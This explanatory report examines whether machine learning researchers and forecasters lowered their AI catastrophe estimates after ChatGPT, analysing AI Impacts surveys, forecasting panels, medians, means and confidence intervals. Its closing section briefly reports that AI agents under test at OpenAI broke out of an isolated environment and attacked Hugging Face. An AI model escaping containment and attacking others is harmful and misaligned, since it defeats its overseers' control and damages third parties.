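# How common lowered AI risk estimates were after ChatGPT: the evidence from surveys and forecasting platforms

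## What counts as a lowered estimate, and which evidence can show one

An AI risk estimate is the probability someone gives to a disaster from advanced artificial intelligence, usually one that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions of people who publish at the leading machine learning venues, and others have polled AI safety researchers and experienced forecasters. These estimates include ones made before and after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

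Some people expected AI risk estimates to fall after ChatGPT's release. An old worry was that a machine would follow instructions literally and disregard what its owner had left unsaid, but language models turned out to follow intentions rather well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 was evidence that specifying human values is easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had claimed. According to Barnett, they replied that the hard part was always getting a system to care about those values, and that GPT-4 has no bearing on that. So it was not obvious that estimates should fall. A few people publicly lowered theirs, and the question is whether many others did too or those few were just outspoken.

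### Same person, outcome, deadline and conditions

An estimate counts as lowered when one person gives a lower probability than before to the same outcome, by the same date, under the same conditions. The definition is strict because two published figures can differ by a factor of ten without anyone having changed their mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median answer to an adapted AI Impacts question fell in the 40–60% band before the event. The median among machine learning researchers in 2023 was 5%. This gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the audience had chosen to come, the adapted question added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", the audience picked bands instead of typing numbers, and the surveys were more than two years apart.

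The outcomes that forecasters estimate differ more than their names suggest. Extinction is the narrowest. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) in 2022, defined it as fewer than 5,000 survivors, according to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023). The forecasting panels define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period, or about 800 million people today. The median expert in the XPT gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, not just AI, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

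Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control. AI Impacts asks about it together with extinction in a single question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment and catastrophe can each happen without the other, since a war could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge, and an irreversible takeover could happen without any deaths. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a typical answer refers to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in that they had other things in mind. "Doom", the word most people use in conversation, covers all these outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent disempowerment among its meanings.

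Small changes in wording can also make it look as if estimates have fallen. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, randomly gave respondents different versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the version about "future AI advances" and 10% for the version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so its probability should, if anything, be lower. Each version had the same median in 2022 as in 2023, so comparing the 2022 answer to the control question with the 2023 answer to the general one would wrongly suggest that estimates had halved.

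Estimates also depend on the question's deadline. A probability of extinction "ever" must be at least as high as one for the next hundred years; in the 2023 survey the means were 16.2% and 14.4%, respectively. When the deadline is a fixed date, an estimate can fall simply because less time remains. Someone who believes the risk is a steady 0.5% a year should put the chance of a disaster within eight years at about 4%, then lower it to about 2% after four years without one. This meets the definition of a downward revision, even though the person thinks AI is as dangerous as before. The effect is large for deadlines such as 2030 and small for 2100.

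Conditions are the easiest part to overlook. One AI Impacts question tells respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will at some point exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and only then to say how likely an extremely bad outcome is. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that such machines arrive by 2100 and a 10% chance of disaster by that date if they do. Leaving aside disasters from lesser systems, her probability of disaster by 2100 is

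0.5 × 0.10 = 5%.

Now suppose that, after seeing language models, she cuts the conditional figure to 7% and raises the chance of arrival to 90%. The product is 6.3%, so her estimate of the risk this century has risen even though she is more optimistic about what advanced AI would do. This case is realistic, since Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

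The answer format can also change an estimate. In one experiment that AI Impacts describes, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that the effect would be as large among AI researchers, and she may be right, but a percentage from one year is still not comparable with odds from another.

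Some survey figures measure something other than the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. One question asked panelists to predict what share of their fellow panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. According to a reader's comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report first presented this figure as a plain probability, and the institute corrected it after criticism.

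### Medians, means and shares

Most of the evidence summarizes a group's answers by their median (the middle answer), mean (the average) or threshold share, which is the percentage of people who answer at or above some level (10% in the AI Impacts reports). A net shift is the change in one of these figures between two dates.

The median, the mean and the share of people above a threshold can each miss lowered estimates or obscure how common they were. If the median is 5%, everyone above it could lower their answer to as little as 5% without changing the median. The mean would fall, but that wouldn't show how many people had lowered their estimates. Among 100 people, one who goes from 90% to 10% lowers the mean by 0.8 percentage points, as much as 80 people who each go down by one point. A threshold share does count people, but only those who cross the threshold. The share of people who answer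 10% or higher would reflect a fall from 10% to 9% but not one from 90% to 10%.

Whether survey answers show a lowered estimate can depend on which statistic is reported. In 2023, the mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% and the median was 5%, because a minority gave very high answers. On the question that assumes high-level machine intelligence, the mean and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more both fell between 2022 and 2023, while the median did not change.

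Even all three together can fail to show that anyone changed their mind. In a group of 100 people, 30 might start at 10% and 70 at 5%. Over a year, the 30 go down to 5%, 30 of the others go up to 10%, and 40 stay at 5%. The totals at each estimate are the same as before, although 60 people changed their answers. The table below counts people by their first and second answers. Sociologists call this a turnover table, and the encyclopedia entry *Panel Studies* treats it as the starting point for any analysis of repeated interviews.

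| | Second answer 5% | Second answer 10% | Total at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer 5% | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| First answer 10% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total at second | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Both times, the median estimate is 5%, the mean is 6.5%, and 30% of the group gives an estimate of 10% or above. Sixty people have changed their estimates, half of them downwards, but someone who saw only the totals in the margins would conclude that nobody had.

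If the same people answer both times, a net shift shows the minimum number who lowered their estimates. Suppose the number of people giving an estimate of 10% or above drops from 30 to 20. At least ten people must have lowered their estimates, and as many as 30 could have dropped below 10% if 20 others rose to 10% or above. If different people answer the second time, the shift doesn't show that anyone lowered their estimate.

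### Four kinds of evidence

The AI Impacts survey is a repeated cross-section, which means it puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. Its strength is that it collects answers from hundreds or thousands of researchers who had never volunteered a view in public. But as Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020) explain in *Longitudinal Surveys*, this kind of design can estimate only net change. A group's average can also move because different people answer, which is called a composition effect. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in two venues in 2022 and in six in 2023. Non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who don't, is also a risk, since only 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023. If that bias were the same every year, it would distort the level of the estimates but not the trend, but there is no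 guarantee that it is.

Counting downward revisions requires a panel, a survey that questions the same people more than once. Panels lose members between waves, which Hillygus and Snell (2017) list among the method's main challenges. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT put the tournament's drop-out rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the most worried members leave first, the group's median falls even if nobody revises an estimate. Comparing each remaining member's answers with their earlier ones avoids this problem, but it can't show whether those who left changed their estimates. People who agree to spend months on forecasting questions are also not typical of their profession.

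Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, continuously aggregates its users' answers into a "community prediction." This aggregate can show that estimates moved in the week a new model came out, which a yearly survey cannot. But it still shows only a net shift, which is hard to interpret because users join, stop forecasting, or leave old forecasts in place.

The fourth kind of evidence is the dated personal statement, in which a named person gives one number and later another. It is the only kind that usually comes with reasons, and these can change what the numbers mean. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that his estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year, but he attributes only a modest part of the rise to new evidence. Most of it came from a new method that discounts his own reasoning less heavily. His figure before any such discount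 is 42.22%, so a careless reader could find two quite different rises in the same essay.

Two estimates may also rest on different assumptions. Lynette Bye reported in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of extinction by AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The lower range applies even if alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) progresses no further. If his earlier range did not assume this, the two aren't strictly comparable, but they would still suggest a real revision, since further progress should only bring the later figure down.

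Statements from memory are weaker evidence. Datta and colleagues point out that people struggle to remember what they thought of a president on a particular day months ago, and "I used to be at 50%" relies on the same kind of recall. Even two properly dated statements can't show how common revisions are, because people whose estimate hasn't changed have little reason to write about it.

### Baselines and follow-ups

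Comparing estimates across ChatGPT's release requires measurements from before and after 30 November 2022. Grace (2022) published the first results of that year's AI Impacts survey on 4 August, nearly four months before the release. The respondent numbers for the series come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts lists two early surveys of safety researchers. One went to about 117 people and drew 44 responses. The other went to 135 people and drew 75 responses, but it was about which disaster scenarios seemed most likely, so it provides no baseline probability. The most recent entry is a LEAP wave described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

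| Date | Source | Who answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom | Four groups of experts | Risks from high-level machine intelligence |
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | 352 machine learning authors | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists |
| 2021 | Survey of people working on long-term AI risk | 44 respondents | Future far less valuable than it could have been, through too little safety research or through AI systems not doing what their deployers intended |
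| 2022, first results 4 August | AI Impacts survey | 738 authors, two venues | As in 2016, plus extinction or disempowerment |
| June–October 2022 | XPT | Experts and superforecasters | Catastrophe and extinction by 2100 |
| **30 November 2022** | **Release of ChatGPT** | | |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts survey | 2,778 authors, six venues | As in 2022, plus a version limited to 100 years |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts survey | 1,580 authors | Nearly identical questions to 2023 |
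| From 20 April 2026 | LEAP wave | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Dates and levels of AI capability |
| Before and after, continuous | Metaculus | Users of the site | Varies by question |

The closest pair of like-for-like surveys is from 2022 and 2023, but much besides ChatGPT's release happened between them. Grace and colleagues mention GPT-4, rival chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, two widely signed open letters on AI safety, and the first steps towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Some of these gave researchers reasons to worry more. A flat result over those fourteen months could mean that few people changed their estimates, or that many did in opposite directions.

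## Machine learning researchers before and after ChatGPT: the 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers before ChatGPT's release, from 12 June to 3 August 2022, and after it, from 5 to 24 October 2023. For the first survey, Grace and colleagues invited a random half of the people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of the about 4,300 people invited, 738 (17%) answered. For the second, they tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at those two conferences or at four other venues. They wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered.

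The invitations described the topic only in broad terms, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to sign up. Most people invited in 2022 and everyone in the main 2023 round were offered $50 to take part. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents it would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". The percentages below are therefore quick estimates, and many respondents might have given different answers a week later.

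### The starting point

In the first survey, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts describes the 2022 survey as a rerun of the 2016 one, with almost all the same questions and with authors from the same two conferences as respondents. The median was 5% again in both 2022 and 2023.

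The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5% while other parts of the distribution moved. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, compared the full sets of answers from 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least a 50% chance tripled, from 3% to 9%. Because they each answered 50% or more, that 9% contributed at least 4.5 percentage points to the 2022 mean of 14%, or about a third of it. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome halved, from 20% to 10%.

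So these researchers had become more pessimistic in the six years before ChatGPT, although the median for the worst outcome did not show it. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others is another reason not to rely on the median. It went to researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. But Zhang's team had reworded many of the questions, so it is hard to say whether the lower figure reflects a change in opinion or the new wording.

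### The direct questions about extinction or disempowerment

"Extremely bad" is a broad category, with extinction given only as an example. To find out what respondents had in mind, Grace and her co-authors added two more direct questions about extinction or disempowerment in 2022, one about "future AI advances" and the other about human inability to control AI.

The table shows the results for these two questions and the long-run impact question, with changes in percentage points. The intervals are calculated from Grace and colleagues' published figures, as explained below.

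| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, mean | 15.7% (149 people) | 16.2% (1,321 people) | +0.5 | −3 to +4 |
| Human inability to control AI causes it, mean | 20.5% (162 people) | 19.4% (661 people) | −1.1 | −6 to +3 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, mean | 14% (559 people) | 9% (2,704 people) | −5 | −8 to −2 |
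| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% (559 people) | 38% (2,704 people) | −10 | −15 to −5 |

Answers to the direct questions barely changed between 2022 and 2023. One mean rose by half a point, the other fell by about one point, and the medians stayed the same. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles was 19 points for the first question and 29 points for the second in both years.

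It would be easy to conclude that researchers' estimates of the risk did not fall, but the 2022 samples are too small for that. The interval for the first question shows why. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary around the mean, was 22.1 points in 2022 and 23 points in 2023. The standard error of the difference between the two means is therefore

√(22.1² / 149 + 23² / 1,321) ≈ 1.9 points.

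The 95% interval for the observed change, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, is 0.5 ± 3.8, or from about −3 to +4. For the control question, it is −1.1 ± 4.5, or from about −6 to +3. These intervals account only for chance differences in who answered. They don't cover the change of venues or the views of people who ignored the invitation.

About nine-tenths of the variance comes from 2022, when only 149 people answered the first question, so having almost nine times as many respondents in 2023 did little to reduce the margin of error. If 1,321 people had answered in 2022 as well, the margin would have been about 1.7 points instead of 3.8.

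The interval includes a fall of three points, which would not be trivial. It could mean that every respondent cut their estimate by about a fifth, or that one in ten lowered theirs by 30 points while everyone else's stayed the same. If the true mean had fallen by three points, samples of these sizes would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in three.

Different people answered the two direct questions, so averaging the two changes is a fair way to pool the evidence. The average is −0.3 points, with a slightly narrower interval of about −3 to +3. A fall of five points or more in the typical mean therefore looks unlikely, but a fall of two or three points, or a rise of two, remains possible.

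### The question on long-run impact

Answers did change on the older question, which assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and was meant for all respondents. Respondents were asked "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity "in the long run", and divided 100% between five outcomes. The 2022 means below come from Grace and the 2023 means from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2022 column adds up to 99% because of rounding.

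| Outcome | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 23% | −1 |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | +3 |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | +1 |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% | 9% | −5 |

Sampling luck is a poor explanation for the fall in the last row. The share of people who gave "extremely bad" at least 10% went down by ten points. The standard error for that change is

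√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points, which gives an interval from about −15 to −5. The fall is more than four standard errors, so it would be very unlikely to appear by chance even though the survey had many questions on which something might have moved.

The published tables give no standard deviations for this question, but the largest possible spread of answers limits how wide the interval for the change in the mean can be. For a given mean, answers between 0% and 100% are most spread out when everybody answers either 0% or 100%. Assuming this unrealistically large spread in both years gives an interval from −8 to −2, so the real interval must be narrower.

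Most of the five-point fall in the mean must have come from fewer or lower answers well above 10%. If a tenth of respondents had gone from 10% to 5%, that would explain the whole drop in the share above the threshold, but it would lower the mean by only half a point. In 2023, one respondent in ten still gave an "extremely bad" outcome a chance of 25% or more.

This change may partly reflect the lower risk estimates that people expected after ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues describe it as a slight move away from extreme outcomes, good or bad, and both figures did fall. "Extremely bad" lost five points, while "extremely good" lost only one, which could easily be noise. The two bad outcomes together fell from 31% in 2022 to 27% in 2023, and the two good ones rose from 50% to 52%, so the answers became slightly more favourable overall.

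Nearly all of the probability that left "extremely bad" went to the mildly good and neutral outcomes, not to "extremely good". Researchers who had decided that advanced AI was safer than they had thought might be expected to raise the chance of an extremely good outcome too, since one reason to doubt it had become weaker. The pattern would also fit researchers who had come to think that advanced AI would have smaller effects, good or bad.

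### Why two similar questions disagree

In 2022, the mean answers to the impact question and the first direct question were less than two points apart, at 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for extinction or disempowerment through future AI advances. In 2023, they were about seven points apart, at 9% and 16.2%.

Grace and her co-authors note that answers to the two kinds of question were close in 2023, and suggest that most of what people meant by "extremely bad" was extinction or disempowerment. This explanation fits the medians, which were all 5% or 10%, but fits the 2023 means less well. Someone who expects a 16% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI should normally put a similar probability on an extremely bad outcome, unless they think weaker systems would cause the disaster or disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad.

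The gap is probably real, but chance could make it look much larger than it is. The impact mean fell by 4.7 points more than the average of the two direct questions. If the impact question again has the widest possible spread and the two changes are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −9 points to just under zero. Independence is a cautious assumption, because the same people answered both kinds of question and their answers will tend to be correlated, which would narrow the interval. But the interval only narrowly excludes zero, and the published means of 14% and 9% are rounded.

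The difference in results might also come from what the questions assume. Only the impact question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, so in the direct questions, greater confidence in its arrival could have cancelled out a lower estimate of its danger. To cancel it out completely, the probability of arrival would have to rise by a factor of 14/9, or about 1.56, which is impossible for anyone who already put that probability above 64%.

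Greater confidence that the machines will arrive may have offset some of the fall, but probably not most of it. The direct questions in the table have no deadline, so the answers depend on whether the machines ever arrive, not on how soon. Few people who forecast them for around 2060 would have put the chance that they ever arrive as low as 60%. This explanation also fits the 2022 figures poorly, because the direct question had the higher mean that year even though it assumed less.

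A more promising explanation is that "future AI advances" also covers weaker systems. If a chatbot helped someone design a virus that caused human extinction, that would count under the direct question, but not under the question about the impact of machines that outperform people at everything. After a year of public chatbots, researchers could have become less worried about high-level machine intelligence and more worried about misuse of the systems that came before it. In 2023, 73% of those asked said that AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. There is no matching figure for 2022, so the surveys cannot show whether that worry had grown.

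The question about human inability to control AI partly tests this explanation. Misuse by people is not obviously a failure to control AI systems, so if the explanation is right, answers to the control question should have fallen along with those for "extremely bad". The mean fell by 1.1 points, but the interval extends to −6, so the result is compatible with a fall of five points or with no fall at all. The 162 respondents from 2022 are too few to give a much more precise estimate.

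The answer formats differ too. A direct question asks for a single probability, so a respondent can answer 20% without considering other outcomes. The impact question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, so raising one means lowering another. ChatGPT may have made middling futures easier to imagine, such as one with more convenient software and more misinformation. Respondents who gave those futures more probability would have had to take it from other outcomes, most obviously the two extremes. Their "extremely bad" answers would then have fallen even if they had not reconsidered the risk of extinction. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the five means fairly well.

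Other parts of the questionnaire also changed. AI Impacts lists changes to "the order and flow of the questions" among the differences from 2022, and some respondents saw questions that were new in 2023. What people have just read can affect their next answer, so these changes could have changed responses even to questions whose wording stayed the same. There is no way to tell from the published results how much this mattered or in which direction.

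Finally, only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. In 2022, 76% of respondents (559 of 738) answered the impact question, compared with 97% in 2023. If the people who left early in 2022 were less interested in AI's future and less worried about it, the 2022 figure was too high. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the matter did give a higher median answer to the extinction question (9%) than those who had thought little about it (5%).

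But early departures can't account for the whole fall. Counting all 738 people would lower the share who gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance from 48% to 38% only if about 7% of the missing 179 had answered that way, which would make them far less worried than the people who did answer. If less worried people were leaving early, their absence should also have raised the 2022 answers to the direct questions, which makes it harder to explain why the answers to only one kind of question changed.

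AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, which would allow a better test than comparing averages. For each year, one could compare the two answers of each person who answered both the impact question and a direct one. If the gap between them grew mainly among people with very high direct answers, that would suggest a change in how worried respondents read the five outcomes. If it grew at all levels, the format or order of the questions would be a more likely explanation.

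The direct questions deserve more weight as evidence of how likely researchers think extinction or disempowerment is, because they name the outcome. The impact question has larger samples, but part of its change may reflect what respondents counted as "extremely bad". Together, the results are consistent with a modest fall in the average estimate but give little support to a large one.

### Arrival dates moved much more

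Researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible show that their answers to AI Impacts can change between surveys. The aggregate forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. A little over a year later, the date had moved to 2047.

This shift is too large to be explained by sampling luck. Half the respondents were asked in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the machines being feasible. Grace and colleagues compared this group's 50% answers from the two surveys, using a test that limits the influence of very high and very low answers. The 2023 answers were about 12.5 years sooner, with an interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The forecast for full automation of all human jobs moved even further, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

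The forecast dates are not very reliable because they depend heavily on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who gave a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the shift between the two surveys. But both surveys used both formats, so the format can't explain the shift. Even the more distant 2023 forecast was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

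Between the two surveys, researchers as a group came to expect much faster progress, but their average answers to the direct risk questions stayed about the same. They may see little connection between when advanced AI arrives and how dangerous it will be. Or expecting less time to prepare may have offset any reassurance they took from language models.

Other answers about risk also changed little between 2022 and 2023. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The share who said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023. That share would probably have risen if ChatGPT had convinced many researchers that the worries were overblown.

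## Machine learning researchers two years after ChatGPT: the survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers for the fourth time in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and published the results in September 2026. The average estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment went up slightly. If using language models were going to reassure a large part of the field, two years should have been long enough for the effect to appear.

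The December 2024 figures below come from a report by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The lower response rate and the exclusions could each have moved the averages. But the six venues were the same as in 2023, so this comparison isn't complicated by a change of venues, as the one between 2022 and 2023 is.

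### The average estimate rose by about two points

The general question was about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances". The mean answer rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%, and the median doubled from 5% to 10%. Two other versions were about human inability to control AI and about the next hundred years. Across all three versions, 1,489 people gave a mean answer of 18.2%, with 51% answering 10% or more and 26% answering 25% or more. A Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also reports 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18% and a median of 10%.

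| Measure | 2023 | December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% | +2.1 points |
| General question, median | 5% | 10% | +5 points |
| All three versions, mean | about 16.6% | 18.2% | about +1.6 points |
| All three versions, share answering at least 10% | 44–48% | 51% | +3 to +7 points |

The 2023 figures for all three versions are calculations from published results. In that year, about half the respondents saw the general version and about a quarter saw each of the others, so the combined mean was

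½ × 16.2 + ¼ × 19.4 + ¼ × 14.4 ≈ 16.6%.

The combined share takes a little more working out. IFLScience quotes a sentence from Grace and colleagues that puts the share between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the version. Only the control version had a median of 10%, so the 51.4% must belong to it. The other two had medians of 5%, which means that fewer than half of the people who saw them answered 10% or more, and one of the two must account for the 41.2%. The combined share was therefore somewhere between 44% and 48%. (The quoted sentence has "greater than 10 percent", but it must mean "at least", because otherwise one of the medians would have been above 10%.)

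Chance could explain much of the rise. Portfolio doesn't say how many people saw each version in 2024. If half of them saw the general one, as in 2023, and their answers varied as widely as before, the standard error of the change in the mean is

√(23² / 1,321 + 23² / 745) ≈ 1.05 points.

The 95% interval then runs from about zero to +4 points. The combined mean is based on more answers, and its interval runs from about zero to +3 points. The best guess for both is a small rise since 2023, and a fall looks unlikely.

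The comparison with 2022 is more relevant to the effect of ChatGPT. The mean answer to the general question was 15.7% before the release and 2.6 points higher in December 2024. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the interval for the change is wide, from about −1 to +7 points. Still, it leaves less room for a fall than the 2023 results, which were compatible with a drop of three points. If the average fell in the first year after ChatGPT, it had probably recovered most of that drop by December 2024.

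These results don't rule out that many individual researchers lowered their estimates. Portfolio also doesn't report the answers to the question on long-run impact, the only question on which the 2023 survey showed a clear fall. The mean for "extremely bad" might have stayed at 9%, fallen further or gone back up. The rise on the direct questions makes a further large fall less plausible, but answers to the two kinds of question had already diverged once.

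### Why the median doubled

The median doubled, which sounds like a big change in opinion, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. Both happened because people answer this kind of question in round numbers. Few researchers believe that the probability is 7% rather than 5% or 10%, so answers cluster at a handful of values, and the median has to jump from one to the next.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reads the quartiles from the results of a December 2024 survey, and they fit the shares that Portfolio reports. A quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more. All three are round numbers. Answers also clustered in 2023, when, according to AI Impacts, the 45th percentile and the median were both 5%.

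The median reaches 10% as soon as half the respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, the combined share was between 44% and 48%, just short of that line. In December 2024, it was 51%, just past it. That is about 759 of the 1,489 people, and the line is at 745. If 15 of those who answered 10% had put 5% instead, fewer than half would have been at 10% or above, and the median would have dropped below 10%, probably all the way to 5%. The mean would have gone down by only

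15 × 5 / 1,489 ≈ 0.05 points.

So the doubling depends on the answers of about one respondent in a hundred. It may not hold for the wider population of researchers, because the 51% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The true share could easily be below half, and another sample of the same size might well have produced a median of 5%.

The same jump appears within the 2023 survey, between two versions of the question. The control version, which went to a random part of the sample, had a mean three points higher than the general version and a median twice as high. Because the group was chosen at random, the difference is better explained by the wording of the question than by how worried the researchers were.

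The mean depends mainly on people well above the median. Suppose that the 49% who answered below 10% gave 2.5% on average, and that the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% gave 13%. For the overall mean to be 18.2%, the remaining 26% must have averaged

(18.2 − 0.49 × 2.5 − 0.25 × 13) / 0.26 ≈ 53%.

On these assumptions, a quarter of the respondents account for three-quarters of the mean. The doubling of the median had little to do with the rise in the mean. If five more people in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the mean would have risen by only 0.25 points. The rest of the 1.6-point rise must have come from other changes, probably among the higher answers, or from chance.

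If the quarter of researchers who answered 1% or less all cut their estimates to a hundredth of what they were, the median wouldn't change and the mean would fall by at most a quarter of a percentage point. So if ChatGPT mostly reassured people who already thought the risk was small, the effect would be hard to see in either statistic.

The median could also exaggerate a fall. With the share at 51%, a slight drop in the next survey could bring the median back to 5%, but that would not mean researchers had halved their estimates. The mean and the shares at 10% and 25% are better guides to any future change.

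### Nearer dates and mostly steady concerns

Researchers' forecast dates for advanced AI moved closer again. The aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042, five years sooner than in the 2023 survey. The wait from the time of the survey fell from 24 years to 18. The date for the automation of all occupations moved from 2116 to 2098, still 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large.

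The nearer dates alone probably don't explain the higher risk estimates, because the dates moved much further between 2022 and 2023, when the average answers to the direct questions hardly changed. Reassurance from language models could have offset the effect of nearer dates that year and then worn off, but there is no independent evidence for this.

Growing fear of misuse isn't an obvious explanation either. The share of researchers with substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools from AI was 73% in 2023 and between 69% and 72% in December 2024. Support for more AI safety research rose only from 70% to 72% over the same period.

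Researchers remained more worried about false information than about machines with the wrong goals. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, but only 46% did so about a powerful AI whose goals were badly set. This seems inconsistent with the 51% who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The different time limits explain part of the discrepancy, because two of the three versions of the extinction question have no deadline and the third allows a hundred years. Respondents may also consider a one-in-ten risk serious but worry more about something they regard as nearly certain.

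One answer on policy did change noticeably. The survey asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and the share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Overall, respondents split almost evenly, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The increase in "much slower" answers would fit a rise in risk estimates among a worried minority. But people could also want a slower pace for other reasons, such as concern about jobs, and the published shares don't show whether those who chose "much slower" also gave the high risk estimates.

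### Missing researchers and later events

The survey probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models. Portfolio reports the survey team's warning that these companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. It isn't clear which way this skews the results, because employees have seen more of the newest systems but also chose to work on them. Some have publicly given high estimates. SMARTmania describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that its sample was unrepresentative, with too many members of safety teams.

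The missing group is unlikely to change the overall average much unless it is large and its estimates are unusual. If a tenth of the field were missing from the survey and had a mean estimate of 30%, including them would raise the overall mean from 18.2% to about 19.4%.

The age of the answers is a more serious limitation. They were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the respondents had not seen any of the models or incidents of 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to SMARTmania. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within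 a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That number resembles the survey's median but is much more pessimistic, because it covers only extinction and only ten years.

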